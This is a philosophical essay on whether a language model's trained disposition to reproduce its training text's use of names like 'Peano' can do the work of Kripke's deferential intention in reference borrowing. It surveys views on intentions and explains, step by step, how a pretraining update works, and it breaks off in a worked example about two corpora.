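# Can a Trained Disposition to Follow Source Usage Replace the Intention to Defer?

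## Kripke's intention condition and what it does

Reference, in the philosophy of language, is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "Aristotle" refers to a particular Greek philosopher, so people can use the name to say true or false things about him. Philosophers have long disagreed about what establishes this relation. It is especially hard to explain for proper names, because most people who use a famous name have never met its bearer, and many know very little about the bearer.

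In *Naming and Necessity* (lectures given in 1970, published in 1980), Saul Kripke proposed that speakers mostly get the reference of a name from one another. Someone who picks up a name from other people must intend to use it with the reference it has for them. This requirement has become a point of dispute about language models, which also get their words from other people, through their training text. It is far from clear that a model intends anything, but some philosophers hold that its training makes the intention unnecessary. Whether they are right depends on what the intention does in Kripke's account.

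### How a name reaches a stranger

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but it is still about Peano. So Luke's word "Peano" referred to Peano, even though Luke's only substantive belief about the man is wrong.

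On an older view, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, this should not happen. According to their description theory, a name refers to whatever fits the description that a speaker associates with it. Luke's description fits Gödel, so Luke would have referred to Gödel and his text to his friend would have been true, but people don't understand the story that way.

Kripke's alternative begins with what he calls an initial "baptism", in which someone names an object by pointing to it or fixes the name's reference with a description. The astronomer Le Verrier may have used a description to name Neptune when he knew it only as the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of others. The name then spreads from speaker to speaker. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name reaches people who have never met the family.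 Kripke imagines one such speaker, who heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the market place, cannot remember from whom, and would have trouble telling him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. That speaker still refers to Feynman. The series of speakers from the baptism to a present use is a *chain of use* (Kripke calls it a "chain of communication"). *Reference borrowing* is coming to use a name with the reference it already has for others, without fixing that reference oneself.

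Not every causal history makes a name refer to its source, though. Our use of "Santa Claus" may lead back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to him. Kripke declined to give a full list of further conditions, saying he was "sort of too lazy at the moment", and he suspected that nobody would ever find one. He claimed only to offer a better picture than the description theory. The main refinement he did state is the requirement about intentions.

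That requirement depends on a distinction between *semantic reference*, which is what a word stands for in the language, and *speaker's reference*, which is what the speaker means to pick out with it on a particular occasion. Suppose a man sees Jones in the distance, takes him for Smith, and says "Smith is raking the leaves." In some sense he has referred to Jones, the person he saw and wanted to comment on, but the name "Smith" still refers to Smith. Kripke devoted a later paper, *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), to this distinction. The intention he requires of a borrower concerns semantic reference. It is a general intention about how to use a name, and a person can have it even while mistaking Jones for Smith.

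### The condition and its readings

Kripke states the condition in one sentence. He thinks that when a name passes from link to link, the receiver must "intend when he learns it" to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. In his example of someone who fails the condition, he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. His use is causally connected with the Emperor of the French, because he got the word from people who were talking about the Emperor. But he does not refer to the Emperor, because he never intended to go on using the name as they did. In a footnote he adds that he could pass the aardvark's name on to other people, whose uses would also have some historical connection with the Emperor, but not one of the required type.

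The speaker must intend to use the word with the same reference as the people they acquired it from. Later writers call this a *deferential intention*. Kripke does not analyse it, and says that his outline takes the notion of intending to use the same reference "as a given", so his readers have had to work out what kind of state it is and when a speaker must be in it.

The first disagreement is over what the intention is about. Luke might intend to refer to Peano in particular, or to whoever the people he got the name from refer to. The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, rejects the demand for an intention about a known individual, because it would require the speaker to know who the bearer is, and the point of Kripke's picture is that he need not. Mandelkern and Linzen reach much the same conclusion. The only version of the requirement they find plausible is a thin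 one, on which the speaker intends the word to refer to whatever its history in his speech community makes it refer to. They add that an implicit intention must be enough, because children refer to things without having any thoughts about speech communities.

The timing of the intention is more contentious. John Searle, a critic of the causal picture, quoted Kripke's sentence and took it to mean that each use of a name comes with an intention directed back at the person who supplied it. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, thinks this is a plain misreading, which he traces to Michael Dummett in 1973. Kripke wrote "when he learns it", which Devitt takes to require an intention only at the time of borrowing. Devitt dislikes talk of "deference" for this reason. On his account, a later use must come from an ability with the name that has the right causal history, but the speaker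 need not know who the lender was, or even that she borrowed the name. He would also go further than Kripke and give a less intellectual, more brutely causal account of the borrowing itself.

Kripke's text is a little less one-sided than Devitt suggests, and seems to contain two accounts of how a name keeps its reference. Bianchi (2012), in *Two Ways of Being a (Direct) Referentialist*, takes the Napoleon passage to mean that the speaker's intention determines the reference anew at every link, although he reports Devitt's objection that the words may concern only the moment when the speaker learns the name. He also points out that the Feynman passage, a few pages earlier, explains the chain without mentioning anyone's intention. There the baptism fixes the reference once and for all, and the chain produces more uses of the same name.

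In *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, Kipper and Soysal use Kripke's intention condition to argue for the description theory. They take the condition to require that whenever a chain of use explains a speaker's reference, the speaker intends to refer to the thing at the end of that chain. Kripke also grants that if someone intends a name to refer to whatever has a certain property, the name refers to that thing because of the intention. Together, these claims imply that the intention fully explains the reference, which leaves a description theory whose description mentions the chain. A defender of the causal picture can block the argument by denying, as Devitt does in his reading of the condition, that the speaker must have the intention all along.

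Kipper and Soysal reply that Devitt's reading can't be right, because speakers can change their minds. They adapt Tyler Burge's thought experiment about a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Suppose the patient meant to follow the experts when he first heard "arthritis", but later decides to use the word for a broader condition that includes inflamed muscles. Surely he can do this, they argue, but if only his intention when he learned the word counted, he would be stuck with the experts' meaning.

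Koch answers that this objection conflates two claims. The first is that an intention to use the word differently is enough to change its reference, which Devitt can accept. The second is that reference lapses unless the speaker keeps up a matching intention. This doesn't follow from the first, and people use names more or less automatically. Koch's own position combines the readings. When a speaker first takes up a name, something must positively secure continuity between other people's past uses and the speaker's future ones, and in humans an intention to refer to whoever the others refer to could plausibly do this. After that, the absence of a conflicting intention is enough. This seems to me to answer the objection as stated, and Kipper and Soysal themselves describe a fallback of this kind as the more promising line for their opponents. Their case against it depends on treating intentions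 as dispositions to revise one's beliefs, which needs separate discussion.

### Five jobs

Koch broadens Kripke's condition from an intention to something that secures continuity, of which an intention is one example. He justifies the change by saying that Kripke wanted the intention to secure continuity and meant to exclude speakers who knowingly depart from standard usage. That is a fair account of the Napoleon passage, but Kripke's other cases suggest that the intention, or the borrowing it belongs to, does more than keep usage steady. We can distinguish five functions, although Kripke never lists them.

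The intention's most basic job is *linking* a use to an earlier practice, so that the match between them is no accident. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast Luke with some ants at a picnic whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about Peano, because nothing connects it with him. Kripke makes the same point in the addenda to *Naming and Necessity*. Discovering a real detective with exactly the exploits of Sherlock Holmes would not show that Conan Doyle had been writing about him, since the resemblance might be coincidence. One would have to find a historical connection. But a historical connection is not enough, because someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has one too. The intention distinguishes continuing a practice from merely having been exposed to it. Kripke says outright that the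 intention does this job, but he does not claim that it guarantees success, and one of his cases suggests that it doesn't. A teacher tells his class that George Smith first squared the circle, using the first name that comes into his head, which happens to be his neighbour's. The pupils may fully intend to use the name as their teacher did, but Kripke doubts, though he isn't sure, that they now have a false belief about the neighbour.

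Many names have more than one bearer, so something also has to select which practice a use continues. Kripke describes a speaker who picked up "Cicero" from Smith and others, who use it for the Roman orator. The speaker later comes to believe that he got it from Jones, who has never heard of any ancient orators and uses "Cicero" for a notorious German spy. Peter Strawson had suggested that a speaker might borrow a reference through a description such as "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", which would mean this speaker is now talking about the spy. Kripke says he is talking about the orator, because the reference depends on the chain through which the name actually reached him, whatever he believes about it. So history does most of the selecting here. The speaker intends to use the name with the same reference as the person he heard it from, whoever that was, and the actual history determines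 who that was.

It is less obvious which name a speaker uses when he has learned both. Bianchi considers the objection that only the speaker's intention could settle this. He replies that choosing a name to utter is different from determining what it refers to, and that an utterance counts as a use of one name because it repeats earlier uses of that name. He leaves for another paper whether repeating must be intentional. The idea that the intention selects the name is therefore a reconstruction from Kripke's cases, and philosophers who accept the rest of his picture disagree about how much of the selection depends on the intention.

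A third job is setting a standard by which a use can be wrong. Kripke says in a footnote that when the man who took Jones for Smith learns the facts, he will withdraw both his statement and his use of the name. That makes sense if he was trying to use "Smith" as a name of Smith, because he then misapplied it. The owner of the aardvark, by contrast, has nothing to take back when told that Napoleon was an emperor, because he was not trying to use the name for the emperor. Hilary Putnam's example of elms and beeches, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, works similarly for common nouns. Someone who cannot tell the two trees apart points to an elm and says "This is a beech." What he says is false, although he could not have discovered this from anything in his own head. Kripke does not describe his condition as the source of a standard, so this job too is a reconstruction, mostly from that footnote.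 It is also the job for which a substitute for the intention needs the most defense, since a regular habit of using a word in a certain way does not obviously make departures from the habit into errors.

Kripke spends most of his time on how speakers can refer to someone despite ignorance or error about them. People who think that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refer to Einstein. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found the Peano axioms first, and if so, people who credit Peano with them still refer to Peano and hold a false belief about him. Devitt thinks everyday cases like these are much stronger evidence than the fictional ones that critics prefer to attack, because anyone who rejects them must say that a great many names, as nearly everyone uses them, fail to refer to what they should. He knows of no philosopher who has done so. Kripke credits the chain for this tolerance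 of ignorance and error. The intention contributes to it only if one reads it as an intention to refer to whoever the others mean. If Kripke had required an intention about a known individual, ignorant speakers would fail the condition, and his account would again require the knowledge that description theorists demand.

Finally, the condition *allows exit*. The aardvark's owner leaves the practice as soon as he hears the name, by deciding to use it for something else. Kripke also allows a speaker to resolve privately that "Gödel" will mean the man, whoever he is, who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. "There's nothing really preventing it," he says. If Gödel in fact stole the proof from an unknown man named Schmidt, that speaker refers to Schmidt, while the rest of us still refer to Gödel. Kripke states this function of the condition explicitly, at least for someone who makes such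 a stipulation, and the case of the arthritis patient extends it to a speaker who gives up a common usage he has long followed. Exit in this sense requires a decision. Names can also shift to a new bearer without anyone deciding that they should, as "Madagascar" did, which raises a separate difficulty.

### The question for language models

A language model is a machine-learning system that captures the statistical patterns of word sequences in a large collection of texts and can generate new text of the same kind. Koch describes the training of current models in roughly three steps. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text that people wrote. Developers then train it on instructions and plausible answers to them, because a pretrained model may respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about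 the capital of Germany. Last, they use human feedback to make its responses more helpful, honest and harmless. The last two steps are called *post-training*. A name like "Peano" enters mainly in pretraining, which leaves the model with a disposition to produce the name in a given context much as its training text would have.

Nobody in this process needs to have intended anything about Peano on the model's behalf. Koch argues that the model's design nonetheless does for it what the intention does for a human learner. Mandelkern and Linzen more cautiously leave open whether a model might have a lightweight, implicit intention to conform to its speech community. The learned disposition might be a deferential intention, if training can produce intentions, or it might do some or all of an intention's five jobs without being one. A photocopier links its copy of a page about Peano to the original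 without knowing anything about him, but nobody would say that it had misapplied his name or was free to stop using it for him. A language model does much more than a photocopier, which leaves the question of how many of the five jobs its learned disposition can do.

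## Intentions understood as dispositions and as functional states

Kripke took the notion of intending for granted, so whether a trained model could meet his condition depends partly on what an intention is. Dispositionalism and functionalism offer the strongest case that it could, because they identify mental states by what those states do, regardless of what they are made of. If either view is right, a model's lack of a brain doesn't rule out its having the intention.

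### What a speaker would do

A disposition is a fact about what a thing would do in given conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. Dispositionalists think mental states are dispositions. Philosophers usually trace the view to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) places Ryle among the "logical" behaviorists, who hold that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how they are disposed to behave. On this view, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that Amelia would drink if someone offered her water, other things being equal.

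On this view, a model's disposition to use "Peano" as its training text does looks like a good candidate for the intention to defer. Luke's intention would consist of dispositions such as using the name where the people he got it from would use it, and changing his use if someone pointed out a mistake. A model with the same dispositions would have the same intention.

The standard objection is that no mental state produces particular behaviour by itself. Gene may believe that it will rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain, and a skilled actor can be disposed to wince and moan without being in pain. Both problems arise for deference. Luke may intend to use "Peano" as others do and still keep writing "Piano" because he can't spell. An actor playing a logician will say "Peano" wherever a logician would, although he may never have wondered whether it is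 anybody's name. The actor is more worrying here because a language model can also produce a character's speech.

Later dispositionalists have loosened the view. Eric Schwitzgebel proposed in 2002 that to believe something is to fit a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that covers what the believer would feel and infer as well as say and do. People can fit the stereotype more or less closely. If intentions work the same way, which is a further step, a model might have many of the dispositions that belong to deferring and lack others, such as being embarrassed at misusing a word. There might then be no sharp answer to whether it intends to defer.

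### States defined by their role

Functionalists answer the objection about Gene by bringing his other mental states into the definition. They hold that a mental state's kind depends on its role in the system it belongs to, meaning its typical causes, effects and interactions with other states. In a simplified version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce worry, a wish to be out of that state and, if nothing stronger interferes, wincing. Some kind of nerve activity may play this role in humans. If a silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to counting anything that traps or kills mice as a mousetrap. On this view, a state is an intention if it has an intention's typical causes and effects, and the state that plays this role in a particular system is the intention's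 *realizer*.

David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to write such definitions without using any mental vocabulary. One collects the generalizations that connect a group of mental states, replaces the name of each state with a variable, and says that there are states standing in those relations. A toy version for deference might run as follows:

There are states *x*, *y* and *z* with the following causal roles. Exposure to other people's use of a name tends to cause *x*, which tends to make one use the name where those people would. Evidence that one's own use differs from theirs tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to bring one's use back into line. *z* tends to displace *x* and to make one use the name for something new.

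Here *x* is the deferential intention, *y* is the belief that one has departed from the others' use, and *z* is an intention to use the name differently, like the aardvark owner's. The definition doesn't require neurons, but a system can't satisfy it by having *x* alone, because the definition picks out *x* partly by what it does in combination with *y* and *z*. A functionalist who wants to credit a model with the intention therefore has to find all three states, related as the definition describes. A realistic version would have many more clauses tying *x* to desires and reasoning.

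Functionalists also disagree about where the clauses should come from. Analytic functionalists take them from what everybody knows about the mind, while psychofunctionalists take them from experimental psychology. A list drawn from psychology might include peculiarities of human speech that no model shares. Kripke appealed to intending as people ordinarily understand it, so the everyday list seems the fairer test of his condition.

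### What an intention does

Michael Bratman's (1987) account of the role intentions play, the most influential one, treats them as parts of larger, incomplete plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains his view with the example of someone who has narrowed the choice of a holiday to Poughkeepsie or Daytona Beach and finds them equally attractive. Forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach settles the matter, although it adds nothing to the merits of the place. The intention must then resist reconsideration, or there would be no point in booking a hotel. It also makes the person think about means, such as how long to stay and what to pack. A desire to go there has none of these effects by itself.

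Much of this carries over to names. When Luke takes up "Peano", he settles on using it for whoever the article was about. He doesn't reconsider this every time he writes the name, and if he wants to know more, he does something suitable, such as searching for it. His state resembles what Bratman calls a policy, a general intention with many instances. Bratman also stressed that intentions let people coordinate, and a shared name is useful for much the same reason.

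Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), argued that an agent does something intentionally only if he knows he is doing it. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down, and this operates a pump that sends poisoned water to a house. If someone asked why he was pumping water and he sincerely said he hadn't been aware of it, he would not be pumping it intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), this knowledge need not be a conscious belief. Davidson objected that a man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may have no idea whether he is succeeding, yet if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that he can know what he is doing if he is able to check the copies and carry on, and that if he has only one attempt, his success is too accidental to be intentional. Davidson still required an agent to know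 what he is doing under at least one description.

A functionalist could add self-knowledge to the role, requiring that the state tend to produce true beliefs about what one is doing. Luke would meet this requirement easily. Asked why he called the man Peano, he would say that this is the man's name. A chatbot would give the same answer, but its training text is full of people explaining why they use names, so it could produce the answer whether or not it described anything in its own processing. Most philosophers of action treat intention as a mental state, but some who follow Anscombe deny that it is one. For them, to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it intentionally, so it would be a mistake to look for the state that realizes a model's intention. This view has trouble with someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He is no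 longer on that route, and it is hard to say what still directs his walk toward it except an intention.

### Realizer or substitute

Suppose a bank guard who intends to lock the vault at ten every night retires. The bank could hire another guard with the same intention, or install a time lock, which would have no intention. Either would keep the vault shut after ten, but if the bolt jammed, only the new guard would look for a padlock.

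The claim that a model's trained disposition can do what Kripke's intention does might mean that the disposition is a realizer of the intention or a substitute for it. If it is a realizer, it resembles the new guard, and the model intends to use the name as others do because it has a state that plays the role of that intention. If it is a substitute, it resembles the time lock, and it does some or all of the five jobs that the intention does in Kripke's account, such as linking a use to an earlier practice, though the model need not intend anything.

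Evidence that the disposition is a realizer of the intention may differ from evidence that it is a substitute for the intention in linking. To show that it is a realizer, we would need evidence that it plays the intention's whole role, including the effects an intention has together with beliefs and competing aims. To show that it is a substitute, we need only show that it links and would continue to do so in a suitable range of circumstances. The time lock is a substitute but not a realizer. A speaker can also have the intention when it fails to do its jobs, as when pupils mean to use "George Smith" as their teacher did, but the teacher has made the story up. A model might also have an intention that concerns something other than deferring.

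The difference also matters for evaluating the critics. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meanings only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. The second premise, if true, would refute the realizer claim. It would not refute the substitute claim, because someone who thinks training replaces the intention already expects the intention to be missing. To refute that claim, they need the first premise, which they defend with different arguments.

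### Five cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. It can replace a householder's intention to keep adjusting the boiler, and it adjusts the heating more reliably than she would. But it plays almost none of the role Bratman gives to intentions. It can't switch to another means of heating the room when the boiler breaks, and it has no other aims that this one must fit with. The householder also sets the standard it maintains. If the sensor drifts and the room settles at 17 degrees, that is a fault because she wanted 20.

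A photocopier does even less, yet it links. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare blowing into a malfunctioning photocopier and being copied by accident. The copied name still refers to the poet, although nobody intended the copy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have meaning, because a copier preserves the meaning of the page that someone wrote. They add that a photograph of a trail left by ants would mean no more than the trail. So both sides accept that copying can link without a further intention. They disagree about systems that compose new sentences, and the photocopier example doesn't resolve that disagreement.

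A parrot that has learned to say "Napoleon" from its owner raises a different difficulty, because it may well have aims. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action distinguishes involuntary behaviour from purposeful activity, such as that of Harry Frankfurt's spider, and both from intentional action. If the parrot says "Napoleon" to get a biscuit, its squawk is purposeful, but it would switch to "Josephine" if that worked better. It has a state somewhat like an intention, but it does not intend to use the name as its owner does. Similarly, evidence that a language model pursues goals would not show that it intends to defer, because its goals might have nothing to do with following anyone's use of a name.

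The *habitual speaker* has used "arthritis" for forty years without ever thinking about deferring to anyone. She surely refers to arthritis, and most accounts of the intention condition aim to include her. Bratman's account can, because *Planning and the Stability of Intention* allows that people often keep to an intention out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it. Whether she has the intention depends on how she would respond if something went wrong. If her doctor told her that arthritis occurs only in joints, she would probably stop using the word for the pain in her thigh, and if she were unsure what it covered, she would ask. Kipper and Soysal, who think that speakers must keep the intention, treat intentions as dispositions to revise one's beliefs, so on their view she has had the intention all along. This reading makes their position more plausible than it first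 sounds, because she doesn't have to keep thinking about other speakers. It also makes the intention much easier for a machine to have. In a case like hers, their position becomes hard to distinguish from Koch's fallback, on which an established user of a name only needs to have no conflicting intention.

Davidson's *climber* is the standard problem case for definitions of this kind. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not drop the man intentionally. This is a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental states cause the right behaviour in the wrong way. Bill Brewer says that the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant here, meaning that the fact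 that the belief and desire gave the climber a reason to let go played no part in making him let go.

Philosophers have tried to say what the right way is. Some require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's isn't, since his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been sticky or if a safety latch had made letting go pointless. Frankfurt required the agent to guide the movement as it happens. Davidson thought it was hopeless to try to specify the right sort of causal history, and Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this pessimism.

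The climber example causes more trouble for the realizer claim than for the substitute claim. Even if a source text caused a model's usage to match it, that doesn't show an intention at work, any more than the climber's loosened grip does. A substitute doesn't need to work through reasons, but it does need to be reliable, and nerves are not a reliable way of letting go of a rope. Sensitivity is a good test of reliability, and a model passes it if its use of "Peano" would have differed had the source differed. The thermostat passes the same test with respect to room temperature, so sensitivity can rule out a fluke but can't establish an intention.

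### How little an intention might require

Anyone who defends the intention condition must accept undemanding intentions to accommodate the habitual speaker. The question is whether a model can also have an intention that undemanding. Mandelkern and Linzen's implicit intention is sub-personal, in the sense that many speakers who have it could not report it. An earlier version of their paper, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, describes it as a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. Someone might deny that models can intend anything on the ground that intending requires consciousness, a grasp of other minds, a representation of oneself, or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen respond to each such argument by warning that nobody should demand more of a model than of a child.

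The warning is fair but limited. A child who can't explain what a speech community is still wants things, recognizes people, and minds being misunderstood. A functionalist would expect states like these to accompany an intention. The child can have the intention without being able to report it, but on a functionalist view a model would still need these related states to have one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also want intentions that ordinary speakers can have without noticing, though they don't regard them as sub-personal, a term Daniel Dennett used for processes as inaccessible to consciousness as digestion. They distinguish explicit attitudes, which are made up of concepts and can be put into words, from implicit ones, which show up in behaviour. They take an implicit intention to be a connection from an internal representation to what a speaker does. In their example, Lucy learns the name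 "Peano" from an unreliable source, as Luke does. They hold that she defers to a webpage's author because she acquired the concept of Peano by reading the page, can combine that concept with her others, and is disposed to express the resulting thoughts with the word "Peano". If she later gave the name to a pet aardvark, she would need a second concept to explain her new uses.

Much of this description is functional. Lucy needs an internal state with the right origin, connections to other states and effects on her speech. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model can have such a state, so their case depends mainly on their reasons for the denial.

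They point out that models process tokens, which are often fragments of words, and conclude that information about which units have meaning is lost. But letters aren't units of meaning either, and people learn words by reading them. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it means the animal or the thing one hits a ball with. This is true of the vector a model initially looks up for a token, but not of the vectors it computes from that one and its context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on the language model BERT in which such vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. They also argue that the same architecture can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so a model has no way of knowing that its data are language. Much the same is true of a neuron, which has no way of knowing whether its signals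 began in the eye or the ear. The question is whether the trained system as a whole distinguishes words from other things, and its architecture doesn't settle that.

Their point about randomness is stronger. When a model generates text, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and at ordinary settings it may answer the same question inconsistently. A human speaker choosing among phrasings is still saying the same thing, but someone who gave one account of how to get across New York today and an incompatible one tomorrow, for no reason, would hardly seem to be expressing a settled view. If intentions settle matters, as Bratman holds, this inconsistency counts against ascribing some intentions to a model, but it counts less against ascribing an intention to defer. A model that gives two different birthplaces for Peano has not settled where he was born, but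 it may still be using the name for the same man both times, just as people with conflicting beliefs about Peano all refer to him.

There is also a disagreement about content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention to belong to a community doesn't determine whether "bat" means the animal or the sporting equipment, so speakers need specific intentions. But they allow that if Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which kind was meant, what she reports depends on the intentions of the person she overheard. They think such cases are rare for ambiguous words, but Sita's case looks very much like Luke's relation to "Peano", and borrowed names are the cases at issue here.

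### Reading intentions off behaviour

Interpretationists, among whom Lederman and Mahowald count Dennett and Davidson, take the less demanding view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances that one can specify independently, and makes its predictions easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple wants to fall does badly, because nobody can say independently when the apple has this desire. The hypothesis that someone bought coffee because she wanted some does well, since it also predicts that she won't want another after drinking three. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but the predictions would be too hard to derive.

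People can be wrong about which explanation is good. Someone who talked for an hour with ELIZA, an early chatbot, might have been convinced that it had opinions, but a description of its lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better. Lederman and Mahowald think that modern models are different. If a user says that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features, a model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of the model's internal weights would be far too complicated to be useful, and it is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a French historian and knows what such people do. Even false answers can fit this pattern, since a model that invents a post at Harvard for Lu will probably also give Lu an office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about everything were wildly inconsistent,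 interpretationists would stop ascribing the belief to it.

Functionalists need internal states that stand in the right causal relations, so findings about a model's internal workings could support or undermine their case. Interpretationists look for a pattern in behaviour as a whole and don't require any particular inner state to correspond to the intention. Lederman and Mahowald therefore expect that research into the inner workings of models won't undermine the interpretationist case, much as neuroscience hasn't undermined the view that people have beliefs.

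But their comparison omits a simple explanation that lies between the belief explanation and the explanation by weights. On this explanation, the model writes what is likely to appear in text of this kind. We can predict the answers about Lu from it quite easily, by asking what people usually write about historians. It also predicts some outputs that the belief explanation doesn't, such as when a model repeats a popular error but gives the correct fact if the question is worded differently. Even if the belief explanation is better overall, that doesn't show that the model intends to defer. For ordinary uses of "Peano", the hypothesis that the model intends to use the name as others do makes nearly the same predictions as the hypothesis that it writes what they would write.

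Lederman and Mahowald's strongest evidence for intentions is a test in which they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe him under it. GPT-4 wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who was recognizably Robespierre. On the usual theory, a speaker can introduce a new name only by intending it to refer to someone. Nobody in the training text uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so if the name refers to him, that text can't be what makes it do so. For anyone who agrees that the invented name refers, this gives some support to the view that models have intentions. It does little to show that they have an intention to defer, because there was no earlier use of the name to defer to.

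### Predicting a token and using a word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a deflationary account of any aims a model might have. They argue that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so if models have any implicit intentions, "they intend to predict the masked token", which is the piece of text hidden from the model during training until it guesses. If that ruled out an intention to use words as other people do, the realizer claim would fail even for someone willing to ascribe intentions to models.

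Inferring what a trained system intends from what its training rewards is doubtful. Parents may praise a toddler for saying "dog" when an adult would have said it, but the toddler's intention, if there is one, is probably about the dog. The objection applies in both directions, since training a model to conform to other people's usage doesn't show that it intends to conform.

One action can also have several descriptions. Anscombe's man pumps water by moving his arm, and he intends to do both. A model might similarly use "Peano" as its sources do by predicting a token. Lederman and Mahowald make a related point with the photocopier, which reliably reproduces words by responding to ink. Both descriptions of the machine are true, and this is what a defender of the substitute claim needs. But for a model to intend to use the name as others do, using it that way would have to matter to the model,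 as the pumping matters to the man.

It is also unclear what an intention to predict a masked token would be about after training. When a chatbot writes a new paragraph, there is no hidden next word for it to predict. The closest equivalent is the word that people would have written there, and an intention to produce that word is close to an intention to use words as people do.

Predicting how others use a name still differs from intending to use it as they do, and another example of Anscombe's shows how. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A predictor is like the detective because it tries to match what other people do, including their mistakes. Someone who intends to use a name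 as others do is like the shopper because their practice guides what she does. Training a language model changes its output to fit a fixed source text, so the process looks the same whether the model resembles the detective or the shopper.

Predicting how someone will use a name differs from intending to use it correctly, as when a man mistakes Jones for Smith. A perfect predictor of his speech should produce "Smith", which is correct as a prediction, but the man himself will take it back when he learns the facts. However, a good predictor of people who correct themselves would also produce the retraction, so a model's apology for misusing a name is poor evidence that it ever intended to use the name correctly.

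## How training makes a model's usage follow its source text

A model's disposition to use "Peano" as its training text does comes mostly from one short procedure, which a computer repeats an enormous number of times. Working through the procedure once by hand makes it clearer what a trained model follows.

### A single update

In pretraining, a program first breaks the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model takes a stretch of this text and scores every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, as a candidate for what comes next. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, describe this as a classification problem. Most of the network turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, and a last layer turns that list into the scores. A function called *softmax* then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e*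 to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a token whose score is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

The training program then looks up the token that actually came next in the text and computes the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicted it. The loss is usually *cross-entropy*, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the token 70%, the loss is about 0.36, and at 30% it is about 1.20. The program then changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

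To find that direction, the program computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the observed probability, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. So the program raises the score of the token that appeared and lowers the rest, making bigger changes where the prediction was further off.

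If the same context appears many times, the observed values average out to the share of cases in which each token follows, which represents the source's usage better than any single token does. Call that share *q* and the model's probability for the token *p*. The average gradient on the token's score is then *p* − *q*, and the average loss is lowest when *p* equals *q* for every token. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a blurry photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. A model that assigns those probabilities will have a lower average loss than one that confidently picks the shirt. Similarly, if writers use a name in two ways, this kind of training pushes a model toward reproducing both uses in the same proportions rather than settling on one.

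### Two corpora

Suppose that only two words ever follow "Napoleon" in a corpus. Writers who mean the emperor use "marched", and a blogger with a pet aardvark named Napoleon, as in Kripke's example, uses "burrowed". "Marched" follows 90% of the time, but the model currently gives it a probability of only 70%.

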